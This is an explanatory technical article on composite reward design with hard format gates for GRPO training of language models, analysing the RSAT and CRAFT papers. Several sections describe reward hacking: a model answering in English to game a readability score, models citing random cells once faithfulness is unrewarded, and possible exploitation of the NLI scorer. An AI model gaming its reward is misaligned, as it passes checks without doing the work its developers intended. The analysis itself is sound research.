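# Composite reward functions with a hard format gate in reinforcement learning for language models

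## How several rewards become one training signal

A composite reward combines several component scores into a single training score, usually as a weighted sum. Engineers use one when they train a language model by reinforcement learning to do several things at once, such as answering a question and citing the evidence. Many composite rewards include a format gate, a rule that penalizes an output or withholds its other rewards if it fails a structural check, such as parsing as JSON (a common text format for structured data).

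Take a small table of football results.

| Club | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 15 | 5 |
| Mill | 11 | 9 |
| Ridge | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a model is given a table and asked how many more matches Harbour won than Mill. It must return a JSON record with a reasoning step, a list of the table cells that support the step, and an answer. It produces three outputs, all with the sentence "Harbour won 15 matches and Mill won 11" and the correct answer, 4. The well-cited output lists the cells with the two clubs' names and win counts. The ill-cited output lists the cells with Ridge's name and losses, which are in the table but irrelevant to the claim. The broken output is missing its closing bracket, so a parser can't read it. Only the well-cited output would help someone check the answer, but a grader that used only the answer would score it the same as the ill-cited one.

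### Rewards that a program computes

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more probable. The scorer can be a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) contrasts that approach with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer matches a known one or whether generated code passes its tests. This method requires questions and a way to check results, but no worked examples of the reasoning.

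In the best-known early case, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, January 2025) added two rewards with equal weight: an accuracy reward for a correct final answer, and a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Fixed rules computed both. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to exploitation during large-scale training. It is hard to avoid them when training for cited evidence, since no simple rule can determine whether a cell supports a sentence.

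### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek-AI trained its model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the company's earlier DeepSeekMath work. For each question the model samples a group of complete outputs, which researchers call rollouts; DeepSeek-AI used 16 per question. The scorer gives each rollout i a total reward Rᵢ. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which yields the rollout's advantage:

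Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The final step updates the model, making every token (a word or piece of a word) somewhat more probable in rollouts with a positive advantage and somewhat less probable in those with a negative advantage. Clipping limits the change by removing the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value based on one batch, and a separate penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

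The group mean replaces the critic, a second network that older algorithms train to predict how much reward to expect. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) train small models to answer table questions with cell citations. They estimate that omitting the critic saves roughly half the memory, which mattered because they trained on a single graphics processor.

Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, which the textbook describes as a bias. If four of eight rollouts earn 1 and the others 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one earns 1, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. When all eight rewards are equal, for example because every output fails in the same way, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

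Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. In the output with the bad citation, the true sentence about wins and the correct answer therefore get the same value as the irrelevant cell coordinates. A single group doesn't show that the citation is the faulty part. This becomes clear only across many comparisons in which the citations differ and the rest stays the same.

### The usual components

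Answer correctness is the simplest reward. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, usually after both are normalized. CRAFT, the method in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), converts text to lower case and strips punctuation and articles before comparing. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "4" and the model writes "4 more matches", precision is 1/3 because one of the three words is right, and recall is 1 because the answer contains the whole reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.5, while exact match would give 0. For longer texts, such as a rebuttal to a peer reviewer, *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the output and reference share in order.

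Citation validity measures whether a citation points to something that exists, regardless of what it contains. RSAT computes it as the fraction of cited cells whose coordinates lie inside the table. An output that cites irrelevant cells therefore scores 1, the same as one that cites the right cells, if all those cells are in the table. CRAFT uses a stricter check that compares the cited documents with a list of those known to contain the evidence, but someone has to supply that list for every training question.

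A model scores faithfulness, which is whether the cited evidence supports the statement it accompanies. One kind of scorer is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. RSAT joins the values of the cited cells into one string, feeds it with the reasoning step to a small NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-base, and uses the estimated probability of entailment as the step's score. It then averages the scores over all steps, counting a step without citations as 0. The score depends heavily on how the program builds the string. If the well-cited output had cited only the two win counts, the evidence would have been just "15" and "11", a poor basis for a claim about Harbour and Mill. Long documents can exceed an NLI model's input limit, so the evaluation program in *Cite Pretrain* (2025) cuts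 each document into segments of 512 tokens, retrieves the most relevant ones and accepts a citation if any of them entails the claim.

The alternative is to use a general language model as a judge, which receives the evidence, the output and written criteria, and returns a verdict. In the evaluation protocol of *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the judge scores a statement 1, 0.5 or 0 according to whether the cited passages together support it fully, partly or not at all. CRAFT instead averages several yes-or-no checks, including whether the answer follows from the reasoning and whether the cited documents support its claims. The two kinds of scorer can overlap. *CiteEval* (2025) lists among its NLI-based metrics one that uses GPT-4o, a general language model, as the NLI model.

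Neither scorer can detect whether the model used the source it cites. A model may already know the answer and attach a suitable reference afterwards. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) calls a citation faithful only if the model actually used the source, and cites a finding that up to 57% of citations from retrieval-based systems fail that test. In RSAT and CRAFT, a high faithfulness score indicates only that the source supports the claim.

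Format is a yes-or-no component. A program tries to parse the output, or checks that the required tags appear in the right order. This takes very little compute and needs no reference answer. The other components depend on format because, if the output does not parse, the program may have no answer field to compare and no citations to look up.

### What a weight does

With the components r₁, r₂ and so on in hand, the designer chooses a weight for each and adds:

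R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

It is natural to read the weights as shares of importance, so that a component with weight 0.5 matters half as much as one with weight 1. Under GRPO that reading is wrong. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the advantage breaks up into one term per component, all over the same denominator:

Aᵢ = [w₁(r₁ᵢ − mean(r₁)) + w₂(r₂ᵢ − mean(r₂)) + …] / std(R)

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, derive this form, with the weights folded into the components. It follows that multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) states the same fact for a single reward. It also follows that a component contributes zero if it gives every rollout in the group the same score, however large its weight.

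Four rollouts for the football question show this. The weights are 1 for the answer and 0.5 each for citation validity and faithfulness.

| Rollout | Answer | Validity | Faithfulness | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, supported | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.95 | +1.30 |
| Right answer, unsupported | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.55 | +0.56 |
| Wrong answer, supported | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
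| Wrong answer, unsupported | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | −1.30 |

Relative to the group mean, the answer moves a rollout's reward up or down by 0.5, faithfulness moves it by 0.2, and validity does not move it. Raising the weight on validity from 0.5 to 50 would leave every advantage in the table unchanged. A component's influence therefore depends on its effective weight, which is its nominal weight times the standard deviation of its scores among the outputs being compared. The effective weights here are the same 0.5, 0.2 and 0, although validity and faithfulness have equal nominal weights.

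Effective weights also change as training proceeds. Suppose the model improves until all four rollouts have the right answer, with faithfulness still at 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Only faithfulness varies, so the advantages become +1, −1, +1 and −1. They would be the same if faithfulness had a weight of 0.05 or 5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. They would be almost the same if the scores were 0.91, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90. An NLI model that returns finely graded probabilities will nearly always produce small differences like these, and when all else in the group is equal, GRPO magnifies them to full size even if they are noise. A judge that can return only three values ties more often, and tied scores add no such noise.

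*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, when reward components are uncorrelated, each component's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In the table, this gives 0.93 for the answer and 0.37 for faithfulness. Differences in scale alone can make the imbalance extreme. Hu and colleagues construct an example with three rewards in which the largest accounts for about 91% of the total reward's variance.

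When reward components correlate, each also carries some of the others' influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a tool-calling task where the format, length and structure rewards drop to zero unless accuracy is positive, so they rise and fall together largely by construction. The shared terms made up an estimated 34% of the variance of the summed signal with two rewards and 57% with four. (The paper uses "effective weights" to mean something different, the weights that a sum applies to the uncorrelated parts of the signal.) These estimates come from whole batches rather than single groups, so the exact percentages do not carry over to plain GRPO, but correlated rewards still carry each other's influence there, and a gate is one way to make rewards correlate.

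Some variants of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation. The overall size of the weights then matters again, much as a learning rate does, but a component that is constant within the group still cancels out. Summing rewards before normalising them can also give different combinations of rewards identical advantages, a problem that *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines.

### Ways to treat format

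Let Q stand for the weighted sum of the other components, and let f be 1 if the output parses and 0 if it does not. The mildest treatment makes format one more summand, as DeepSeek-AI did:

R = Q + w·f

An additive penalty leaves outputs that parse alone and subtracts a fixed amount p from those that fail. RSAT uses p = 1:

R = Q − p·(1 − f)

Under GRPO, the bonus and the penalty are equivalent whenever w = p. The two rewards then differ by a constant, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

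A third form multiplies, so that an output that fails to parse loses everything else:

R = f·Q

A format gate can cover only some of the reward components. In CRAFT, the answer and citation rewards are 0 when the format check fails, but the judge's faithfulness reward is computed independently of that check. GDPO, a paper from NVIDIA, gives a general rule in which one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold. If that other reward is answer correctness, the rule acts as a correctness gate.

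All three are hard gates, either open or shut. A smooth gate scales the reward by a factor g that changes gradually between 0 and 1, for example through the S-shaped logistic function σ:

R = g·Q, with g = σ(α(x − τ))

Here x is a measured property of the output, τ is the value of x at which the factor equals one half, and α sets how steeply the factor rises. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona multiply two such factors, one for the length of the reasoning and one for its overlap with the source text. They keep the format check in the sum as an ordinary component.

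The choice affects more than format. The three outputs from the opening can illustrate this, with the same weights and with faithfulness scores of 0.9 for the well-cited output and 0.1 for the ill-cited one. In this example, a lenient program still finds the right answer in the broken output and gives that answer a score of 1, but it cannot read the output's citations.

| Treatment of format | Rewards (well-cited, ill-cited, broken) | Advantages |
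|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95, 1.55, 1.00 | +1.16, +0.13, −1.28 |
| Summand with weight 0.5 | 2.45, 2.05, 1.00 | +1.01, +0.35, −1.36 |
| Other rewards set to zero | 1.95, 1.55, 0.00 | +0.93, +0.46, −1.39 |
| Penalty of 2 | 1.95, 1.55, −1.00 | +0.85, +0.55, −1.40 |

When format failures are common, a strong gate mostly trains format. Harsher treatment of the broken output makes it account for more of the group's spread in reward, which brings the advantages of the other two outputs closer together. The gap between good and irrelevant citations shrinks from 1.03 to 0.31. The output with irrelevant citations even receives a positive advantage, which grows as the treatment gets harsher, so the update makes those citations more probable only because another output failed to parse. In a group of just the two outputs that parse, its advantage would have been −1.

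Once every rollout parses, each hard gate affects them all equally and no longer influences the advantage. This is a reason to teach the format before reinforcement learning starts, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example outputs. A smooth gate's factor still varies between rollouts, so it continues to act as another reward component, whatever x measures.

### Reward hacking

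Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers meant to reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under it, the true reward function and the proxy used in training are hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonus items and never follows the course.

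Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot with a simple composite reward. The owner values three clean rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, the opposite of the owner's ranking. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible for a robot that simply cleans or skips each room, so leaving a component out is sometimes safe. But they prove that over the full range of behaviours that involve chance, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all behaviours identically or one of them is constant. A language model samples its outputs, so it is more like a robot that acts randomly, and the practical question for composite rewards is whether the model will learn to exploit the reward during training.

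The problem remains when a program does the checking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that verifiable rewards are narrow because a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it, which encourages lucky guesses and invented reasoning. Citation validity is narrower still, since citing any cell inside the table earns full marks. A model might also cite every cell to raise the chance that some of them support the claim, so RSAT adds a parsimony component to discourage this.

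A model trained on a composite reward can exploit one component while neglecting another, and the components' effective weights help to explain which one it neglects. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of a translation-quality score and a readability score as the reward. In the published training curves for one model, readability consistently had the larger standard deviation. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 under GRPO, while its translation quality fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it returned simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language-model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. This rose to 68.8% when the team divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding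 them.

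## RSAT: table answers that cite their cells

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy designed RSAT to help people check a model's answers about tables. When a model answers in ordinary prose, the reader has to search the table for the figures behind the answer. A model trained with RSAT gives its reasoning in steps and cites the coordinates of the cells that are supposed to support each step. The reward is simple enough to compute by hand, and they removed its components one at a time to see what each contributed.

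Before RSAT, Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) had applied reinforcement learning to table question answering, fact verification and the translation of questions into database queries in *Reasoning-Table*. *Table-R1* comes closer to citation because it rewards the model for finding the right region of the table as well as the right answer, though the region reward decays during training. Scoring the region requires a label for the correct one. RSAT needs no such labels because it uses an NLI model to estimate whether the cited cells entail the reasoning step. This saves a great deal of annotation, but most doubts about the results come from relying on the NLI model.

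### Two phases of training

The output is a JSON record with a list of reasoning steps and a final answer. Each step has a sentence and a list of cells, written as row and column numbers. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained six small models to produce these records: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The questions came from three public datasets. WikiTableQuestions mostly has short answers, FeTaQA has answers in full sentences, and in TabFact the task is to judge whether a claim about a table is true.

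The first phase is SFT. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, wrote the examples, each with three or four steps that cite one to four cells apiece. Gajjar reports about 1,000 examples in *RSAT.app*, the project's web page. A program checked that every example parsed, that its cells lay inside the table and that it had the right number of steps. Examples that failed went back to Claude with instructions specific to the error. The WikiTableQuestions examples took 18 batches of repairs, while those for the other two datasets passed the first time. The program did not check whether the cells supported the sentences. The small models therefore learned from examples whose format and citations were guaranteed to be valid, but whose faithfulness depended on Claude.

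The second phase is GRPO. The model sampled eight rollouts for each question at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the choice of words fairly random. The researchers used TRL, an open-source training library. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* divides GRPO into four steps. The first generates the outputs, and the second uses the composite reward to compute their advantages. Each model trained for 250 updates, which took between 105 and 265 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 5 to 18 minutes for SFT.

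### The reward, term by term

RSAT scores each rollout with the formula

R = F1 + 0.3·validity + 0.5·faithfulness + 0.2·parsimony − p

where p is 1 if the output fails to parse as JSON and 0 otherwise. The first three terms work as described earlier: word overlap with the reference answer, the share of cited cells that lie inside the table, and the average entailment probability of the steps. Where a question has several reference answers, the program uses the best match for F1.

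The parsimony term penalizes steps that cite many cells. A step scores 1 if it cites up to three cells and loses 0.2 for each further cell, reaching 0 at eight. The program averages these scores over the steps. Since parsimony has a weight of 0.2 and faithfulness a weight of 0.5, a fourth cell increases the reward only if it raises the step's entailment probability by more than 0.08. A step that cites nothing also scores 1 for parsimony but 0 for faithfulness.

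In the earlier football question, the reference answer is 4. Suppose the model's record contains these two steps and gives the answer "4 more matches". Rows and columns are numbered from 0, so the three clubs are in rows 0 to 2.

| Step | Cited cells | Entailment probability | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour won 15 matches | [0,0], [0,1] | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mill won 11, so Harbour won 4 more | [0,1], [0,2], [1,0], [1,1], [1,2], [3,1] | 0.3 | 0.4 |

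The answer has an F1 of 0.5, as computed earlier. Seven of the eight citations are valid, because [3,1] lies below the last row, so validity is 0.875. Faithfulness is the mean of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6, and parsimony is the mean of 1.0 and 0.4, which is 0.7. The entailment probabilities are invented, but the rest follows from the formulas:

R = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 1.20

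Two easy changes would raise this score. Shortening the answer to "4" adds 0.5. Deleting the second step adds about 0.25, since validity and parsimony both rise to 1 and faithfulness to 0.9. The record would then score 1.45, even though it would contain nothing about Mill and no longer show where the 4 came from.

### Does subtracting 1 make a hard gate?

Whether the −1 works as a hard gate depends on what the other four scorers return for broken text. Their formulas start from an answer, steps and cells that a program has extracted from the output. If the program extracts nothing, the four terms are 0 and the output scores −1.

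Valid outputs score between 0 and 2, so in that case every valid output scores higher than every broken one. In practice the margin is wider than 1, because a valid record scores exactly 0 only if its answer is completely wrong and every step has at least eight citations, all outside the table. A record with a wrong answer and one arbitrary cell from inside the table scores about 0.5.

If a more forgiving program could recover only the answer from broken text, the output would score at most 1 − 1 = 0, no better than the worst valid record. The gate would fail only if the program could also recover the citations. A broken but otherwise perfect record would then score 1 despite the −1 penalty, more than a valid record with a poor answer and poor support.

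Even when every broken output scores −1, a habit that causes some extra parse failures can raise the average reward if it improves the valid outputs enough. Suppose a model's outputs always parse and average 1.5. If a new style of writing breaks the JSON one time in ten, the valid outputs must improve by about 0.28 to keep the average the same. If broken outputs scored 0, as they do when a gate zeroes every other reward, an improvement of about 0.17 would be enough. The lower the score for a broken output, the more the valid outputs must improve to make up for risky syntax.

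### One broken output in a group of eight

The penalty also affects the outputs that do parse, because GRPO compares all eight rollouts with one another. Suppose four rollouts score 1.4 and four score 1.6. Faithfulness alone could account for the difference of 0.2, for instance if it is 0.5 in the weaker outputs and 0.9 in the stronger ones. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1, a gap of 2.

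If one of the weaker outputs loses a bracket and scores −1, the mean falls to 1.2 and the standard deviation, computed over the whole group, rises to about 0.84. The seven valid outputs have the same rewards as before, but their advantages are now +0.24 and +0.48.

| Group of eight | Weaker valid output (1.4) | Stronger valid output (1.6) | Broken output | Gap between valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
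| All parse | −1.00 | +1.00 | none | 2.00 |
| One broken, scored 0 | +0.15 | +0.54 | −2.60 | 0.39 |
| One broken, scored −1 | +0.24 | +0.48 | −2.63 | 0.24 |
| Two broken, scored −1 | +0.45 | +0.64 | −1.73 | 0.18 |

A single failure cuts the gap by a factor of more than eight and, as in the earlier group of three, makes the weaker outputs' advantage positive. Most of this reduction occurs even if the broken output scores 0, which leaves a gap of 0.39. Lowering that score to −1 reduces the gap to 0.24.

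After SFT, RSAT's models produced valid JSON about 99% of the time. If each rollout parses independently with that probability, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one failure. If only 90% of rollouts parsed, about 57% of groups would contain a failure, and most updates would train syntax at the expense of citations. SFT also helps when a model starts out so poor at the format that whole groups fail, because the model learns nothing from those groups.

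The training curves leave some doubt about whether parse failures were that rare from the start. The mean reward rose from about 0.75 to about 1.5. Faithfulness improved by 0.6 on the test questions, which adds 0.3 to the reward after weighting, and parsimony can have added at most 0.2. Citation validity had little room to improve, so the remaining 0.25 must have come mostly from better answers or fewer parse failures. A drop of ten percentage points in the failure rate would account for most of it.

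### What the second phase changed

The six models' average faithfulness rose from 0.224 after SFT alone to 0.826 after GRPO. After GRPO, citation validity was 0.992 and more than 97% of outputs were valid JSON. Faithfulness reached 0.972 for Llama 8B and 0.977 for Qwen 7B, but only 0.480 for Llama 1B. Qwen 1.5B had the largest relative gain in faithfulness, a 5.7-fold increase.

The models' answers are harder to judge. With the full reward, F1 was 0.619 for Qwen 7B and 0.647 for Llama 8B. Exact match never exceeded 0.018 in any experiment, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy attribute to strict matching of paraphrased answers. F1 is less strict, but it is a weak test of correctness when answers are sentences. If the reference is "Harbour won 4 more matches than Mill" and the model writes 5 instead of 4, six of the seven words match and F1 is 0.86. The wrong number lowers the reward by 0.14,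 as much as a 0.29 drop in faithfulness would. The answer has the largest nominal weight in the formula, but on questions like this one, much of its score doesn't depend on the answer being right.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also tried having a model reason and answer freely first, then map its reasoning to cells in a second pass. Only about 12% of the second-pass outputs were valid JSON. Most of the failures contained no JSON because the models repeated the question, continued in prose or stopped early. The researchers conclude that small models lack the working memory to reread a table and add citations afterwards.

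A memory limit doesn't explain the results well. It should ease as models grow, but the success rate fell from 19.8% for Llama 1B to 4.0% for Llama 8B. RSAT attributes the decline to the longer free text that larger models write in the second pass, which sounds more like a habit than a lack of capacity. RSAT's models had practised their format on about a thousand examples. Unless the comparison models had similar practice at the second pass, the experiment mainly measures the benefit of format training.

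### Removing one component at a time

For the largest model of each family, the researchers repeated the training with one reward component missing.

| Model | Reward | Answer F1 | Faithfulness | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Full | 0.619 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| Qwen 7B | No faithfulness | 0.635 | 0.117 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 7B | No parsimony | 0.612 | 0.952 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | No citation validity | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.993 |
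| Llama 8B | Full | 0.647 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B | No faithfulness | 0.638 | 0.031 | 0.996 |
| Llama 8B | No parsimony | 0.626 | 0.899 | 0.575 |
| Llama 8B | No citation validity | 0.617 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

Without the faithfulness reward, reinforcement learning halved Qwen 7B's faithfulness score, from 0.234 after SFT to 0.117. The reward formula may explain the drop. When no component checks a cell's contents, a step that cites one arbitrary cell from the table earns the full reward for both validity and parsimony. SFT had trained the model to imitate citations that Claude chose for their content, but nothing in the second phase rewarded choosing cells that way. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy describe the resulting citations as essentially random and say that the model games the remaining rewards. Every other score stayed high, so monitoring only format, validity and answers would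 not have revealed the problem.

This result conflicts with their suggestion that the 22% faithfulness after SFT is roughly what a model would get by citing valid cells at random. The citations they call random scored 12% in one model and 3% in the other. The number of cells cited may explain part of the difference. In an example they print, the SFT version of Qwen 7B cites 15 cells (five whole rows) in one step, and citing that many makes it more likely to include the right ones. The SFT models may also have cited relevant cells fairly often without the NLI model detecting it, since it is given only the cell values. Scoring Claude's own examples with the same NLI model would help distinguish these possibilities.

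Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy see a mild tension between answering and citing, because F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.635 when Qwen 7B no longer had to justify its answers. In Llama 8B, however, F1 fell from 0.647 to 0.638. The computing budget suggests one run for each variant, so neither change is strong evidence. A strong tension should have shown up here, because validity and parsimony were both near their maximum. Answer F1 was almost the only component that could still vary within a group, so nearly all of the GRPO advantage would have come from it.

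Removing parsimony led the models to cite five or six cells per step instead of one or two. The parsimony scores of 0.604 and 0.575 are consistent with this, since a step that cites five cells earns 0.6. Faithfulness also fell, to 0.952 in Qwen and 0.899 in Llama. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy say that over-citation dilutes the evidence. If so, the faithfulness reward should already discourage it to some extent, but the ablation shows that the parsimony term is needed to keep citations low. Of the reward components, only the format check takes less compute.

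The citation term had the smallest effect. Without it, faithfulness fell by about 4% in both models, which might be chance given a single run per variant. The researchers call the term a safety net, since SFT had already taught the models to produce valid coordinates. If nearly every rollout scores 1 on the term, its effective weight is close to 0. The faithfulness term also discourages invalid citations, because a step that relies on a cell outside the table has no value there to support it and will usually score badly.

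### How far the weights are documented

The ablations remove a component entirely and never try it at half or double its weight, so they show that the faithfulness reward has to be present, but not that 0.5 is a good value for it. The training statistics list running time, final reward and entropy for each model, but not the standard deviation of each component, which a reader would need to work out the effective weights. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy describe their reward as centred on faithfulness, although answer F1 has twice the nominal weight of faithfulness. The description may still be accurate if faithfulness varied more within groups than F1 did. On the project page, Gajjar lists faithfulness, validity and parsimony under the reward design, but omits answer F1 and says only that a weighted combination enables "balanced optimization".

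For the largest models, the test scores, combined using the published weights, roughly match the final training reward. Qwen 7B's test scores contribute 0.619 for the answer, about 0.30 for validity, 0.49 for faithfulness and 0.20 for parsimony, which total 1.61, against a final reward of 1.59. The same sum for Llama 8B is 1.63, against a final reward of 1.66. Llama 1B fits less well. To reach its final reward of 1.459 with a faithfulness of 0.480, it would need an answer F1 of at least 0.72, well above what Llama 8B achieved on the test questions. Perhaps the last training batches were easy, or the small model's citations scored better in training than on the test.

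### From four steps to one

Claude's examples had three or four steps, but after GRPO some of the models averaged one. Outputs shrank from about 250 tokens after SFT to between 71 and 211, depending on the model. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy attribute the shortening to the parsimony reward, which Gajjar's project page says penalizes unnecessarily long reasoning chains. They leave open whether the outputs are concise or over-compressed.

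The parsimony formula does not penalize extra steps. It counts the cells cited in each step and averages over the steps, so one step with three cells earns the same score of 1 as four steps with three cells each. At most, it could reduce the number of steps indirectly, by leading the model to drop steps that cite too many cells.

Averaging faithfulness over steps is a more likely cause, because a model can raise the mean by dropping the weakest step. If three steps have entailment probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, their mean is 0.72. Keeping only the first raises the mean to 0.95 and adds about 0.12 to the reward. The weakest step is often the one that makes the main inference, such as a subtraction or a comparison across rows, because no single cell contains its result. The final answer needs no citation and gets no entailment score, so a model can move the hard inference from the steps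 to the answer, as in the football example, where deleting the second step raised the total. With shorter records, the model also has fewer chances to produce invalid JSON.

We would need the transcripts to tell whether RSAT's models did this, but the one published example is fairly reassuring. The question is about a concert tour, and the answer is a span of time. The trained Qwen 7B cites one cell per step, and those cells contain the dates that establish the span, while the SFT version cited 15 cells. Both versions give slightly imprecise dates in the answer. But the trained model's output here has more than one step. A model that averages a single step must often answer questions that depend on two or more facts without showing a chain from the cells to the answer, however high its faithfulness score. One way to remove the incentive would be to score the answer as well, against all the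 cells that the record cites.

### The same scorer in training and testing

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge a more basic weakness in the faithfulness score of 0.826. DeBERTa, the NLI model that computed it, also computed the reward during training. The small models may have learned to cite cells that support their statements, or only to write text that DeBERTa rates highly.

The ablation does not settle this worry. Faithfulness collapses without the faithfulness reward, but this would happen whether the reward had taught the model to cite better or to exploit DeBERTa. The ablation proves that the reward caused the improvement in DeBERTa's score, but not that citations improved by the same amount. The training curves have the same limitation. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy advise other engineers to watch the reward instead of the loss, which stays near zero under GRPO, but exploiting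 DeBERTa would raise the reward just as better citations would.

There is some reason to suspect a gap between the two. DeBERTa receives only the cell values, which are often a poor basis for a whole sentence, and the trained models typically cite just one or two cells per step. Scores above 0.97 therefore mean either that the steps add little to what is in the cells, or that DeBERTa accepts sentences that go further than the evidence. Steps that add little would be faithful but not very informative. If DeBERTa is too lenient, training would have taught the models to exploit its errors. Some tables have cells that contain full phrases, so the suspicion doesn't apply to every case.

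Two tests could separate the explanations without new training. A different NLI model or a language-model judge could rescore the same outputs. The researchers could also replace the cited cells with others from the same table and see whether the score falls, as it should if the cells' content matters. The project page claims strong generalization to unseen table schemas, but all the test questions came from the three datasets used in training, and the paper lists unfamiliar domains such as finance and medicine as untested.

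Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call human evaluation the most pressing next step and propose using 50 to 100 examples. They add that a reward model trained on human judgments could replace DeBERTa and would break the circularity entirely, but this is true only if the new model isn't also used for testing. Human raters would be a better check. With 100 examples and a true rate of 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. A sample that size could distinguish the average after GRPO from the average after SFT, but it could not confirm the difference between 0.977 with the parsimony reward and 0.952 without it.

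## CRAFT: all other rewards set to zero when the format fails

RSAT subtracts 1 when an output fails to parse and leaves the other rewards in place. In *CRAFT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also set the other rewards to zero. They have since revised the paper heavily and retitled it *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*. The latest version exempts one reward from the gate. Many of the results also changed, and the two versions reach opposite conclusions about how to train the smallest model.

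### The task and the four rewards

CRAFT trains models on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The model receives a question and a numbered set of retrieved documents, some of which contain the necessary facts while the rest are distractors. The questions come from the public datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Half of the 20,000 training questions are from MuSiQue, the hardest of the three, whose questions chain two to four facts. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

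The output, called a trace, has four tagged fields: a plan that splits the question into smaller ones, a list of the documents the model intends to use, the reasoning, and the answer. Each trace can earn four rewards, each between 0 and 1 with a weight of 1.

The format reward is 1 if every tag appears in the right order. The citation reward compares the model's document list with the gold documents, which the dataset's creators marked as containing the evidence. The earlier version uses an F1 score for this. If the gold documents are 1, 7 and 9 and the model lists 7 and 13, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. Listing every document would give perfect recall but poor precision, so CRAFT doesn't need a separate parsimony term like RSAT's. The latest version scores the list more coarsely, as 1, 0.5 or 0. The answer reward is word-overlap F1 in the earlier version and exact match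 in the latest.

The fourth reward averages the results of up to four yes-or-no checks that a judge runs on the trace. One HotpotQA question asks what type of radio station played the songs of the group behind the album *Holiday Harmony*. Document 6 identifies the group as America, and document 7 mentions airplay on pop and soft rock stations. The untrained model listed documents 6 and 7 but reasoned from document 8, which is about another group, and answered "Adult Contemporary". The trained 7B model used documents 6 and 7 and answered correctly.

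| Check | Untrained model | Trained 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reasoning follow the plan? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cite only documents on the list? | No, it cites document 8 | Yes |
| Does the answer follow from the reasoning? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the cited documents support the claims? | No, document 8 concerns another group | Yes |
| Judge reward | 0.5 | 1 |

The untrained model's citation reward depends only on which documents it lists. If documents 6 and 7 are the gold documents, it earns the full 1 for citations even though it reasoned from something else. With 1 for format, 0.5 from the judge and 0 for the answer, its total is 2.5 out of 4.

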